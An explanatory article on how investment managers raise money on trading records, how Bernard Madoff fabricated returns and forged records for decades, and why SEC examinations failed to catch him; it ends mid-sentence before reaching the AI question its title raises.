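# Raising money on a trading record: Madoff, the checks that followed, and whether an AI could do it

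## How does a trading record bring in other people's money?

Investment managers are people and firms that invest other people's money. They win clients by showing the returns on their earlier investments, known as their track record. Clients treat this record as evidence of how the manager will perform, though they can rarely inspect the trades behind it. Bernard Madoff, a New York financier whose fraud collapsed in December 2008, attracted money for decades by reporting returns that never happened. Other managers have since raised money on real, embellished and false records. AI systems can now trade too, which raises the question of whether software could attract money in the same way, with a genuine record or a false one.

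Managers usually raise outside money through a private fund, which takes investments from wealthy people and institutions rather than the public. Hedge funds are the best-known kind. They borrow, bet on falling prices and trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) more freely than the mutual funds that ordinary savers buy. Hedge fund assets reached a record $5.64 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026).

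### The parties to a fund

A fund is a separate legal entity, typically a partnership or a company. Its investors, such as pension funds, insurance companies and rich individuals, own shares in it. The investment adviser, or manager, is the firm that decides what the fund buys and sells.

Several outside firms also work for the fund. A prime broker, usually a large bank, carries out trades and lends the fund money and securities. A custodian, often the prime broker itself, holds the fund's cash and securities. An administrator keeps the books and calculates what each investor's share is worth, and an auditor examines the accounts once a year. According to *Hedge Fund Launches, Liquidations Rise to Begin Volatile 2026* (2026), a release from HFR, which tracks the industry, the top prime brokers early in 2026 were Goldman Sachs, UBS, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley, and the top administrators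 were SS&C GlobeOp, Citco and State Street.

These firms are more independent at some funds than at others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, collects the details on *Form ADV*. In the 2016 version, an adviser has to state whether the fund uses an administrator other than the adviser's own firm, whether the custodian is a related company, who sends investors their statements, and what percentage of the assets an unrelated party valued. An adviser can answer that it does much of this itself.

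The administrator's main job is to calculate the fund's net asset value (NAV), which is its assets minus its debts. A fund with $120 million of securities and cash that owes its broker $20 million has a NAV of $100 million. If investors hold a million shares, each share is worth $100. The monthly change in value per share, after fees, is the fund's return, and the series of these returns makes up its track record.

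### From subscription to monthly statement

Suppose an investor puts in one dollar. The investor reads the offering memorandum, which sets out the strategy, risks and fees, then signs a subscription agreement and wires the dollar to the fund's bank account. The administrator credits the investor with a dollar's worth of shares at the current NAV. The manager tells the broker what to buy, and the dollar helps buy securities that the custodian holds. At the end of the month, the administrator prices each of the fund's positions, subtracts debts and fees, and calculates the new NAV.

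If a fund charges 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits, and its investments gain 2% in a month, a dollar invested grows to $1.02 before fees. The fund then takes about 0.17 cents for that month's share of the annual fee and 0.4 cents as its share of the profit, so the investor's statement shows about $1.014.

The investor depends on the manager's word at several points. Before the investor puts any money in, both the past returns and the description of the strategy come from the manager. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on hedge funds warns that a manager also generally has authority to access and transfer the fund's assets. In one of the bulletin's examples, the SEC alleged that a manager named Gerasimowicz had put most of a fund's assets into a private business owned by his own affiliated company, while marketing the fund as a diversified portfolio of mainly public shares.

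At month-end, an administrator will notice shares that do not exist if it takes the list of holdings straight from an independent custodian, but not if the list comes from the manager or a custodian the manager controls. Prices can also depend on the manager. Anyone can look up the price of a share that trades on an exchange, but a loan to a private company has no public price, and many hedge funds give themselves wide discretion over how to value it.

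An investor's account statement can also be false. The SEC alleged that the manager behind Lion Capital Management took more than $550,000 from a retired schoolteacher who regarded him as a close family friend, spent it on his mortgage, office rent and salaries, and gave her statements showing gains that did not exist. The bulletin advises investors to consider contacting the administrator, auditor and broker directly, which is sensible because otherwise the manager supplies both the figures and their confirmation.

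Withdrawing money is the one test of a fund that almost any investor can run, but a successful withdrawal proves only that the fund had enough cash that day, not where the cash came from. Investors can run this test only occasionally, because hedge funds often refuse withdrawals for the first year or longer, then allow them monthly, quarterly or annually, and may suspend them when markets are in trouble.

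### What the manager gains

The manager gains control of the clients' money, within the terms of the fund, and a claim to fees, but does not own the money. Under the US custody rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), an adviser has custody of client assets merely by holding a position that gives access to them, such as general partner of a partnership. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) makes it a fraudulent practice for a registered adviser to have custody unless a "qualified custodian", in practice usually a bank or broker, maintains the assets.

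A good trader wants clients because of the fees. Someone who has $1 million and earns 30% a year makes $0.3 million in the first year. Reaching $100 million at that rate takes about 17.6 years (log 100 / log 1.3), before tax and with nothing spent. A manager who earns the same 30% on $100 million of clients' money, and charges the traditional 2% of assets and 20% of profits, collects $8 million in the first year ($2 million plus $6 million). The trader's own account would not earn that much in a single year until its fourteenth.

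| Return in the year | Gain or loss on $1 million of one's own | Fees on $100 million of clients' money | Clients' result after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.3 million | $8 million | $22 million |
| 10% | $0.1 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 0% | nothing | $2 million | −$2 million |
| −20% | −$0.2 million | $2 million | −$22 million |

The table uses the simplest calculation for both fees. Some funds deduct the annual fee before they calculate the profit share, which would reduce the top figure to $7.6 million. The traditional rates are also higher than the industry averages, which HFR put at 1.32% for the annual fee and 15.78% for the profit share early in 2026. Those averages would yield about $6.1 million on the same $100 million.

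The bottom row matters most for the manager's incentives. A manager with none of their own money in the fund shares in its gains but not its losses, so a performance fee could encourage bigger risks, as the SEC points out. The common remedy is a high watermark, under which the manager takes no share of profits until the fund has passed its previous peak. *Emerging Manager Survey 2026* (2026), by the hedge fund trade body AIMA and the broker Marex, found that 80% of 180 managers, all managing less than $1 billion, used one. It found that 36% also had a hurdle rate, a minimum return that the fund must beat before the manager earns a profit share.

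The $8 million in fees has to cover the firm's costs, so it is not one person's pay. The managers in the survey employed between nine and ten people on average and needed $82.9 million of assets to break even. Even the group with less than $100 million needed $57.4 million. A trader with a good method but only $1 million cannot cover those costs from a percentage fee on their own account, so they need outside money to run such a business.

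Fees also depend on the NAV, which someone has to decide. If a manager marks up a hard-to-price holding by $10 million, the fund's reported profit rises by $10 million and a 20% profit share rises by $2 million, without any sale or cash coming in. A manager who invents the entire 30% can take the same $8 million out of clients' deposits.

### Why past returns sell

An investor choosing a manager wants to know how skilled the manager will be, which nobody can observe. The strategy is often secret, sometimes for the good reason that competitors could copy it. But the investor can see past returns immediately and compare them across managers with entirely different strategies.

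Investors demand a surprisingly short trading record. AIMA and Marex surveyed 50 investors, who wanted 1.27 years on average, down from 1.52 in 2024. Of these investors, 58% would consider a fund with a year or less of trading. They already invest with small managers, so a large pension fund would probably want a longer record.

A single year's returns depend a lot on luck. A manager with no skill, whose annual results scatter around the market's with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, will beat the market by 15 points or more in roughly one year out of six. HFR estimated that 166 hedge funds opened in the first quarter of 2026. If all their managers had no skill and the same spread of results, about 26 would still beat the market by that much in their first year.

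Professional investors look at how bumpy the returns were as well as how high. The standard measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility (the standard deviation) of returns. If government bills pay 4%, a fund that averages 30% with volatility of 30% has a Sharpe ratio of 26/30, or about 0.87. A fund that averages 12% with volatility of 4% has a ratio of 8/4, or 2. The second fund is better for anyone who can borrow. An investor who borrows three dollars at 4% for each dollar of their own, and puts all four into the fund, earns an average of 36% with volatility of 16%. A smooth, moderate record can therefore appeal more to a sophisticated investor than a dramatic one, whether or not the record is true.

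Investors seem to want to put more money into hedge funds after strong returns. Hedge funds gained 7.0% on average in the first half of the year, and Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026) reported that 50% of surveyed allocators (institutions that place money with outside managers) planned to increase their hedge fund holdings, though Goldman is a prime broker and earns more when hedge funds grow. But the latest quarter's return doesn't settle where the money goes. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Funds Drew $36 Billion of Net Inflows in the Third Quarter* (2026) reported that funds took in that sum while losing 0.7%, right after a quarter in which they gained 12.3%.

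Outsiders have trouble checking a hedge fund's returns. US securities law dictates how mutual funds must calculate the performance they advertise, but hedge funds need not follow any standard method. The SEC suggests asking whether a figure reflects cash or assets the fund actually received or only the manager's estimate of a change in value, and whether it is net of fees. Some managers are too small to have to register or file public reports. Official bodies also find hedge funds hard to examine. The International Monetary Fund called them "inherently opaque" in October 2026, according to Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026), although it was worried about borrowing and risk rather than honesty.

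Before they commit money, investors carry out checks known as due diligence. Some of these checks concern the strategy. The rest, called operational due diligence, cover the manager's controls, service providers, cash handling and honesty. In the AIMA and Marex survey, 86% of investors named operational due diligence concerns as a barrier to investing, more than named fees or an unrealistic business plan. Managers reported that a new investment took an average of 7.5 months from first meeting to allocation.

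### Earned, flattered and invented records

An earned record comes from real trades in real accounts and includes the bad months and the failed accounts. The money exists, though the returns may come more from luck or borrowing than from skill.

A flattered record is based on real trades but makes the manager's results look better than they are. One way to do this is to select which accounts to show. Suppose a manager opens eight small accounts with different bets, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. On average, one of the eight will beat it three years running, and the manager shows that one to investors and closes the others. Another way is to change how investments are valued. *Avoiding the SEC's Crosshairs*, by the law firm Stradling, summarises a case in which the SEC alleged that a portfolio manager began to value a fund's largest investment at "par value", contrary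 to the fund's stated policy, and so marked it up significantly. The SEC objected that investors did not know about the change, not that par was an improper way to value the investment. The defendants settled and agreed to pay back about $2.8 million in fees.

An invented record has no trades behind it, or none that produced the reported returns. Regulators knew about this kind of fraud before Madoff's arrest. The SEC's investor guide *Hedging Your Bets*, which was online in September 2008, described hedge fund advisers who had misrepresented their track records and sent phony account statements to hide theft.

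An investor can quickly expose an invented record by asking the custodian what the fund holds, provided the custodian really is independent. This won't expose a flattered record, because the assets exist. To expose one, the investor needs an outside price for each holding and a full list of every account the manager has run. A record earned by luck will pass these checks, and only more years of returns can expose it.

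Managers can also move from one kind to another. The SEC alleged that a manager named Alleca raised money for a fund that was supposed to invest in other hedge funds, but he traded securities with the money instead and lost heavily. He then allegedly set up two more funds and used their investors' money to pay people leaving the first, costing investors $17 million.

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays existing investors with money from newer ones. It is named after Charles Ponzi, who in the 1920s promised a 50% return within a few months on a supposed investment in international mail coupons, according to the SEC's *Ponzi Schemes*. The scheme needs a constant supply of new money and tends to collapse when recruitment slows or many clients want to leave at once. The warning signs in the SEC's *Ponzi Scheme* include returns that stay positive whatever the market does.

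How long such a fraud can last depends heavily on the return it reports. Suppose a manager takes in $100 million, invests none of it and reports 10% a year. After five years the clients' statements total $161 million, while the bank account holds at most the original $100 million. Nobody finds out as long as few clients withdraw, and clients who believe they are earning a steady 10% have little reason to. Ponzi's promise of 50% every three months was much harder to keep up, because at that rate the sum owed to investors doubles in about five months, compared with more than seven years at 10% a year.

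## How did Madoff manufacture his returns for decades?

Madoff kept his invented returns near the slow end of that range. *Trustee's Statement of Material Facts in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (Picard, 2025), by Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee liquidating Madoff's firm, puts the reported returns at 10% to 12% in most years from 1996 to 2008, with a high of 20% in 1999 and no losing year. Madoff's staff made up the trades behind these figures, and his firm issued both the reports of the trades and the documents that seemed to prove them.

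### Two businesses in one building

Madoff registered as a securities broker in January 1960. His firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, became known as a market maker, meaning it continually quoted prices at which it would buy or sell a share and earned the difference between them. It also traded with its own money. By 1992 it handled a daily volume equal to about 9% of the New York Stock Exchange's, and Madoff had served as chairman of Nasdaq, the electronic stock market.

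In 1987 the firm moved to the Lipstick Building, at 885 Third Avenue in Manhattan. The traders worked on the 18th and 19th floors and the investment advisory business on the 17th, according to a filing in another of Picard's lawsuits, Justia's *Irving H. Picard v. Saul B. Katz et al*. The trading business ran on its own computer, which staff called "House 5". In American Banker's *The IT Secrets from the Liar's Lair*, a former employee said that people had no job titles and that nobody knew what the others were doing. The advisory business took in clients' money for decades, but the firm did not register as an investment adviser until 2006.

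The trading upstairs was real, and Picard's investigators matched the traders' shares to outside records. But *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2024), by a forensic accountant the trustee's lawyers hired, concluded that the trading business had been losing money since at least mid-2002 and could not have carried on without cash from the advisory clients. The firm booked that cash as trading revenue and commissions. Madoff insisted that this side of the firm was "legitimate, profitable, and successful in all respects", and that his brother and two sons ran it. The business helped reassure clients, yet for about its last six years it was partly funded by their deposits.

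### When the fraud began

Madoff said at his guilty plea that the fraud began in the early 1990s (*United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009). He said that institutions had committed money to him during a recession and expected to beat the market, and that he felt compelled to satisfy them "at any cost". The prosecutor said at the same hearing that the government did not accept all of his account, and that the scheme had started at least as early as the 1980s.

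Dubinsky dates the fraud earlier still, having found no evidence that the advisory business made any trades for its clients, going back to the 1970s. At that time Madoff claimed to practise convertible arbitrage, buying bonds or preferred shares exchangeable for ordinary shares and selling the ordinary shares short to profit from a gap in price. But clients' records showed trades in convertible securities after the issuing company had converted them, and some trades were larger than the whole market's volume in that security. David Kugel, who worked at the firm, admitted in his guilty plea that there was no legitimate trading for advisory clients as far back as the 1970s.

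Dubinsky was working for one side, at $1,350 an hour, and some of the oldest records no longer exist. Still, the earlier date looks better supported, because Kugel was incriminating himself and the impossible trades don't depend on anyone's memory. Madoff did change his explanation of the returns in the early 1990s. In 1992 the SEC investigated Avellino & Bienes, an accounting firm that had collected money for him, and afterwards he moved clients from convertible arbitrage to a strategy he called split-strike conversion.

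### The strategy that clients thought they owned

According to charges brought by the U.S. Department of Justice (2009), Madoff told clients he would buy a basket of roughly 35 to 50 stocks from the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and that the basket would closely follow the index. To limit the risk, he would buy put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, called the strike. He would also sell call options, which pay the buyer if the index rises above their strike. Selling calls brings in money but gives up any gains beyond that level. At times he would sell everything and hold US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt.

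Take an index that stands at 100 and a basket of shares that costs $100 and follows it exactly. Suppose the manager buys a put with a strike of 98 for $1.60 and sells a call with a strike of 102 for $1.40. The options cost a net $0.20. If the index is at S when the options expire, the profit on the whole position is:

(S − 100) + max(98 − S, 0) − max(S − 102, 0) − 0.20

| Index at expiry | Shares | Put | Call | Net cost of options | Total |
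|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −$15 | +$13 | $0 | −$0.20 | −$2.20 |
| 98 | −$2 | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 | −$2.20 |
| 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| 102 | +$2 | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 | +$1.80 |
| 115 | +$15 | $0 | −$13 | −$0.20 | +$1.80 |

The position can't lose more than $2.20 or gain more than $1.80. Traders call this a collar, and many honest investors use it. It made a good cover story because a collar's returns would be smoother than the market's.

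The collar doesn't explain why Madoff's returns were almost always positive. A return of 10% a year is about 0.8% a month. If the options in the example last a month, and every month ends at either the 1.80% maximum gain or the 2.20% maximum loss, the manager needs the gain three months out of four (0.75 × 1.80 − 0.25 × 2.20 = 0.80). A collar still loses money when the index falls, and the S&P 100 lost 37% in its worst year over the period that Picard's investigators examined. Madoff said he chose when to be in the market and when to hold Treasury bills, so clients had to take on trust that his record came from a talent for timing.

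### Trades written after the fact

Madoff's staff on the 17th floor wrote down trades after they knew how prices had moved, whereas a real trader has to buy before finding out whether the price was good. Frank DiPascali, who joined the firm from high school in 1975 and came to supervise that floor, pleaded guilty to ten charges in August 2009. He told the judge that he had used past prices to post purchases and sales as if they had happened at the time (*United States of America v. Frank DiPascali*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009).

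Madoff set each client's return in advance, and DiPascali added invented trades to the client's statements until they showed that rate. The SEC (2009) alleged that the returns were between 10% and 17% a year. Dubinsky found that staff watched certain accounts through the year and, usually in December, added extra invented gains to those falling short, a practice known in the office as "schtupping".

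Much of the fabrication was low-tech. According to Business Insider's *The Way Bernie Madoff Faked Trades Sounds Almost Too Simple*, DiPascali testified in 2013 that the prices for the fake trades came from newspapers. They reached Annette Bongiorno, who handled many of the client accounts, on index cards in a small metal box about once a month. Bongiorno also altered old statements. Carrier Management (2013) reported that prosecutors showed the jury her handwritten notes, and in one she asked for a money transfer on an old Avellino & Bienes statement to be changed to a General Motors dividend.

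The advisory business had its own IBM computer, which ran programs written in-house to generate the trades and print the paperwork. Over the years, the business mailed millions of pages to clients.

### What the staff forged

Madoff's firm sent clients false trade confirmations and account statements. Madoff admitted that clients could not have told from these documents that the trades never took place. The statements showed $4.3 billion of dividends between 1998 and 2008, in more than 8,300 entries. Picard's investigators could not match any of these entries to money coming into the bank.

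The staff made false ledgers and false trade blotters, a broker's daily lists of its trades, to show regulators. DiPascali admitted to preparing such blotters for the SEC in January 2006 and to making more false records in April 2008. The firm also wired money between New York and London so that its bank records would seem to show commissions on client trades. One transfer in March 2007 was for about $14 million, the amount the commissions would have been if the trades had been real.

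The most important forgeries were reports from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central US depository that records which broker holds which shares. An outsider who doubts a broker's statement can compare it with the DTC's records. Dubinsky found dozens of fake DTC screens in the firm's files, as well as software for printing imitation DTC reports. He pointed out that a firm that owned the shares would not have needed this software, because it could have printed the real report.

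Madoff also needed an auditor. He used Friehling & Horowitz, a firm in the suburbs north of New York with two accountants and a part-time secretary. Jerome Horowitz was semi-retired, so in practice David Friehling audited the supposedly multibillion-dollar business alone. Friehling pleaded guilty in November 2009 and admitted signing off on Madoff's filings without doing proper audits. He had also invested his own money with Madoff, which should have disqualified him as auditor. Dubinsky found templates of the audit firm's opinions at Madoff's own offices. The judge spared Friehling prison, partly because he had not known the extent of the fraud and had cooperated with prosecutors.

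### What the employees knew

The fraud required more paperwork than one person could have produced, though Madoff claimed to have acted alone. DiPascali, Kugel, and several other employees pleaded guilty, including Irwin Lipkin, his son Eric, and Madoff's brother Peter, the firm's chief compliance officer. A jury convicted five more: Bongiorno; Daniel Bonventre, who managed operations; Joann Crupi; and the programmers Jerome O'Hara and George Perez.

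DiPascali's interviews with the FBI show how some of them became suspicious. O'Hara and Perez asked DiPascali over dinner whether the business was a scam, and he laughed it off and told them Madoff was honest, according to Treasury & Risk's *CFO Tells How He Helped Madoff* (2012). They also asked Madoff why there was no sign of any trades, and he lost his temper. DiPascali later told the FBI he had wondered why they took so long to ask.

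DiPascali was hoping for a shorter sentence when he described his colleagues, so what he said about them needs some caution. His evidence about the trades is stronger because bank and depository records agree with it. He also said he had long believed Madoff had other assets he could sell if clients wanted their money back. If that is true, DiPascali did not know how little money there was, even though he ran the 17th floor.

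### One firm held everything

Madoff's clients had accounts at his own brokerage. His firm chose the investments, claimed to carry out the trades, claimed to hold the securities and sent out the statements. On the Form ADV he filed after registering in 2006, he certified that the firm had custody of clients' securities. No separate custodian had a list of holdings that could be compared with his.

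The trustee's investigators eventually obtained the outside records. The shares in the firm's only DTC account matched the trading business's books, and none of the advisory clients' trades had passed through it. The Options Clearing Corporation keeps the equivalent records for options. On 31 October 2005 the firm held 20 contracts of a particular S&P 100 call, while clients' statements for that day showed 658,342. At the end of 2007 the statements showed about $57 billion of Treasury bills, while the trading business held $80 million.

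The firm did buy some real Treasury bills with clients' money through other brokers, but only to earn interest on cash it had no immediate use for. The bills' maturity dates, purchase dates or amounts did not match those on clients' statements.

Clients' deposits went into one account at JPMorgan Chase, which Picard calls the 703 account after the last digits of its number. Over the firm's last ten years, customers supplied 97% of the money that came in, and the rest was interest and similar income. No money came in from selling clients' securities, and none went out to buy any. When clients asked for their profits, the firm paid them from this account through two others. *Madoff's Assistant*, SEC Actions' summary of the SEC's case against DiPascali, repeats the regulator's description of the account as a "slush fund". The account's bank statements would have shown that the firm wasn't investing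 the money, but clients saw only the statements that Madoff's firm printed.

### Why modest returns lasted

How long a Ponzi scheme lasts depends on how much clients withdraw as well as on the return it reports. Suppose clients give a manager $100, which he leaves in a bank at no interest. He tells them they are earning 10% a year, and each year they withdraw 5% of the balance they had at the start of it, so the balance on their statements grows by 5% a year.

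They take out $5 in the first year, $5.25 in the second and $5.51 in the third. After t years the total is 100 × (1.05^t − 1). The cash runs out when this reaches $100, which happens when 1.05^t = 2. Even with no new money, that takes log 2 / log 1.05, or about 14.2 years.

If the manager promises 40% a year and clients withdraw 20%, the stated balance grows by 20% a year and the cash runs out when 1.2^t = 2, after 3.8 years. In both cases, the statements show $200 when the cash runs out, and clients as a group have received what they put in.

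New deposits can postpone the collapse, but they add to the balance the manager has to pretend to have. If each year's deposits exactly replace the withdrawals, that balance grows at the full promised rate, and so does the amount of new money the manager has to find.

| For each $100 at the start | 10% promised, 5% withdrawn | 40% promised, 20% withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the cash runs out, with no new money | 14.2 | 3.8 |
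| New money needed in the first year to replace withdrawals | $5 | $20 |
| New money needed in the year after ten years of this | $13 | $579 |

A manager who promises 40% a year has to become one of the best fundraisers in the world within a decade. One who promises 10% has to raise 10% more each year, which a manager with a good reputation can do for a long time.

If the pot earns 4% interest in Treasury bills, the 14.2 years become about 19. But the model leaves out the clients' money that Madoff used to support the trading business and his own way of life. According to Picard's filing, the firm took two short-term loans from JPMorgan, totalling $145 million, in November 2005 and January 2006, and had repaid them by June 2006. The firm may have been short of cash at the time.

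The kind of client also mattered. Many of Madoff's clients were charities or people who wanted to preserve wealth. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation that believed it was earning 10% needed to withdraw only about half of its supposed profit. Madoff didn't have to offer these clients much more than the market's long-run return, and he offered it without the bad years. Much of the later money came through feeder funds, which collected it from their own investors and passed it on to him.

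The scheme also depended on examiners not checking its paperwork against outside records. DiPascali lied to the SEC in January 2006, and Madoff lied to it under oath that May, when he claimed that he was buying clients' shares in European markets.

### Collapse, losses and recoveries

The model assumes that clients withdraw a steady share each year, but withdrawal requests jumped in the autumn of 2008 as markets collapsed. Investors who had lost money elsewhere wanted cash from Madoff, who was still reporting a gain. He put the requests at about $7 billion. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities, and federal agents arrested him on 11 December 2008.

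Prosecutors calculated that clients' statements for the end of November 2008 added up to $64.8 billion. According to Picard, the firm had $530 million of assets when it failed. If clients had asked for even 1% of what their statements showed, the firm could not have paid them in full.

Picard puts the firm's liabilities at $19.7 billion. The total on the statements was roughly $45 billion higher, and most of that difference was profit that Madoff had made up. This affects who counts as a victim, and for how much. Quimbee's *In re Madoff*, a case summary, describes a client called the Diana Trust, which had deposited $320,000. Madoff's firm reported its 2007 balance as $1,046,460. By 2008 the trust had withdrawn $407,500 more than it put in, so although it lost a million dollars on paper, it had gained cash that other clients had deposited.

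Picard measured each client's loss as the cash they deposited minus the cash they withdrew, and the courts upheld this. About half of the direct investors lost nothing by that measure, although it leaves out what they could have earned elsewhere and the tax they paid on invented profits. It also let him sue some of the people and funds that had withdrawn more than they deposited, and share what he recovered among those who had withdrawn less. By 2025 he had recovered more than $14 billion, a large part of the missing principal. That June he was still asking a judge to rule against an investor, Square One Fund.

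The Justice Department ran a separate fund with money it had seized, including a large payment from JPMorgan. By the time the fund finished in December 2024, it had paid about $4.3 billion to some 40,000 people, many of whom had invested through feeder funds and had never held an account with Madoff. A judge sentenced Madoff to 150 years in June 2009, and he died in prison in 2021.

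## Why did warnings and examinations not stop Madoff?

The SEC had the power to obtain the outside records that would have exposed Madoff. Its inspector general, H. David Kotz, told the Senate Banking Committee that the SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's advisory business between June 1992 and December 2008, and had known of two sceptical press articles (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). In that time SEC staff carried out three examinations, which are inspections of a firm's records, and two investigations, which can lead to charges, but they never verified Madoff's trading with an independent party.

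| Date | Who raised the alarm | What they reported | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | People who knew of an unregistered fund | An associate of Madoff was offering "100%" safe investments | Examined Madoff, investigated the associate |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston | Madoff's returns and options volumes were impossible | Investigated after the last version |
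| May 2001 | The magazines *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* | Nobody could copy Madoff's returns | Nothing until other complaints arrived |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Madoff's options trades did not show up in market volume | Examined Madoff from Washington, 2004 |
| April 2004 | Staff of an investment firm, in internal e-mails | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trades | Examined Madoff from New York, 2005 |
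| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million | Madoff might be running a sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale" | No new examination |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's billions with his firm's money and kept two sets of records | No new examination |

### 1992: records from the suspect

In 1992 the SEC suspected Avellino & Bienes, the accounting firm that collected money for Madoff, of running a Ponzi scheme. Its investigators learned that all of the money went to Madoff, who claimed to have gone years without a loss. They made sure the firm's customers got their money back but took no steps to investigate Madoff. Kotz pointed out that the staff seemed not to have considered where the repayments came from, which could have been Madoff's other clients.

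The examiners looked at records from the DTC, the central share depository, but they got them from Madoff, whose staff forged such reports. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that asking the DTC directly would have exposed the fraud sixteen years earlier.

### Two examinations at once

In May 2003, a hedge fund manager who had studied Madoff as a possible investment complained to the SEC. He asked why Madoff's returns were unrelated to the stock market's and why no independent custodian held the assets. The SEC's examinations office in Washington regarded him as highly credible but did nothing for more than six months. It acted in December 2003, after colleagues passed on a separate tip that Madoff might be front-running, which means trading ahead of a client's large order to profit when the order moves the price.

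The team planned its work around front-running because that was its area of expertise, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). On 17 December it drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulator, for Madoff's trading data. It never sent the letter, and the examiners said later that the data would have taken too long to review. In January an SEC manager telephoned the hedge fund manager and discussed whether Madoff was carrying out his strategy at all, but the team didn't change its plan. Supervisors then moved the examiners to a project on mutual funds, and the examiners never returned to Madoff or wrote up their findings.

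Staff in New York had meanwhile come across the investment firm's e-mails. They found the e-mails credible, then waited eight months for an examiner who knew about options. Neither office knew that the other was examining Madoff until May 2005, when he told the New York team that the Washington office already had the information they were asking for.

Madoff told the New York examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options in January 2004, so the examiners dropped the question of who was selling them to him. Yet his firm had given the examiners trade confirmations listing 2005 options trades for Fairfield Sentry, a large feeder fund.

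The examiners also wanted to know who cleared the trades, or handled the exchange of cash and shares. Madoff named the British bank Barclays. An SEC assistant director wrote to Barclays, which replied that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account and had made no recent transactions in it. Barclays added that a British affiliate also dealt with a Madoff company, but nobody at the SEC contacted the affiliate. The assistant director assumed that the trades had gone through a foreign broker, according to the inspector general's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The examiners did not recall seeing Barclays's reply.

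In June the examiners asked to visit some of the feeder funds. Their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then pulled their money out of Madoff's firm. The team concluded that Madoff was not front-running and closed the examination. The supervisor later admitted that they had never found out how Madoff was making his returns, and that he couldn't rule out something else illegal.

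### Markopolos and the 2006 investigation

Markopolos had been writing to the SEC's Boston office since 2000. New York staff dropped his 2001 submission after one day, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). In his 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 warning signs, some mathematical, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". This time Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief in New York, asked for the opinion of Peter Lamore, who had examined Madoff that year.

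In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005), a chain of e-mails, Lamore wrote that Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition", wanted to make money from exposing a fraud, and understood Madoff's operations less well than the examiners did. His colleague John Nee agreed that a Ponzi scheme was unlikely, though there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does". Lamore admitted that earlier talk of a Ponzi scheme had left him "a bit spooked", but he felt much better after reading the analysis. His point about money was weak, because Markopolos had noted in the same chain that the government's reward covered only insider trading cases, so it would have paid him nothing for exposing a Ponzi scheme. When Lamore and Nee dismissed the best complaint the SEC had received, they were relying on an examination that had verified none of Madoff's trades.

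The Enforcement Division opened an investigation but spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the feeder funds told their investors enough. Contracts for the options trades would have shown who was on the other side. In a May 2006 e-mail, one of the investigators wrote that Madoff had told the staff he had no such contracts (Suh 2006, *Madoff (Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices, NY-7563-A)*). The staff asked the NASD whether Madoff's firm had held any options on a particular date, were told it had not, and did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly trading with Madoff, but decided not to send it.

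Two days before Madoff was due to testify, an NASD official who had answered the investigators' questions about options told them they needed to do more homework first, but they went ahead anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized* reports that Madoff attributed his returns to his "gut feel" for the market's direction. He also said that his clients' trades cleared through his account at the DTC, and gave the investigators the account number.

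Madoff later told Kotz's office that he thought it was "the end game, over", and expected the SEC to call the DTC on Monday morning. He isn't a reliable witness, but Kotz's review of the files confirmed that nobody checked. The fraud went on for another two and a half years. Madoff also used the examinations to win over hesitant potential investors, telling them that the SEC had already looked at his firm.

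### What the depository's records showed

In 2009 Kotz hired FTI Consulting, a forensic firm, to run the checks that the SEC's staff had not run. FTI compared account statements and trade confirmations that the New York examiners had collected in 2005 with records from the DTC, from the NASD's successor, and from the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which settles trades between brokers.

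| Date | Feeder fund | According to Madoff's paperwork | According to outside records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2005 | Fairfield Sentry | 35,682,300 shares held, in 14 large companies | 90,200 shares held at the DTC | 396 to 1 |
| 14 March 2005 | Two Kingate funds | 1,643,600 Oracle shares traded | About 136,850 Oracle shares reported to Nasdaq | 12 to 1 |

The 90,200 shares were everything Madoff's firm held in those 14 companies, and most of them probably belonged to its market-making business. The Daily Kos blog reports that Madoff claimed holdings of $2.5 billion and really had $18 million to $24 million, though it describes the holdings as index options, while FTI compared shares. Account records that the SEC later published include a January 2005 entry for 509,070 Exxon Mobil shares worth $25.8 million, which is more than the blog's highest figure for what Madoff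 really held.

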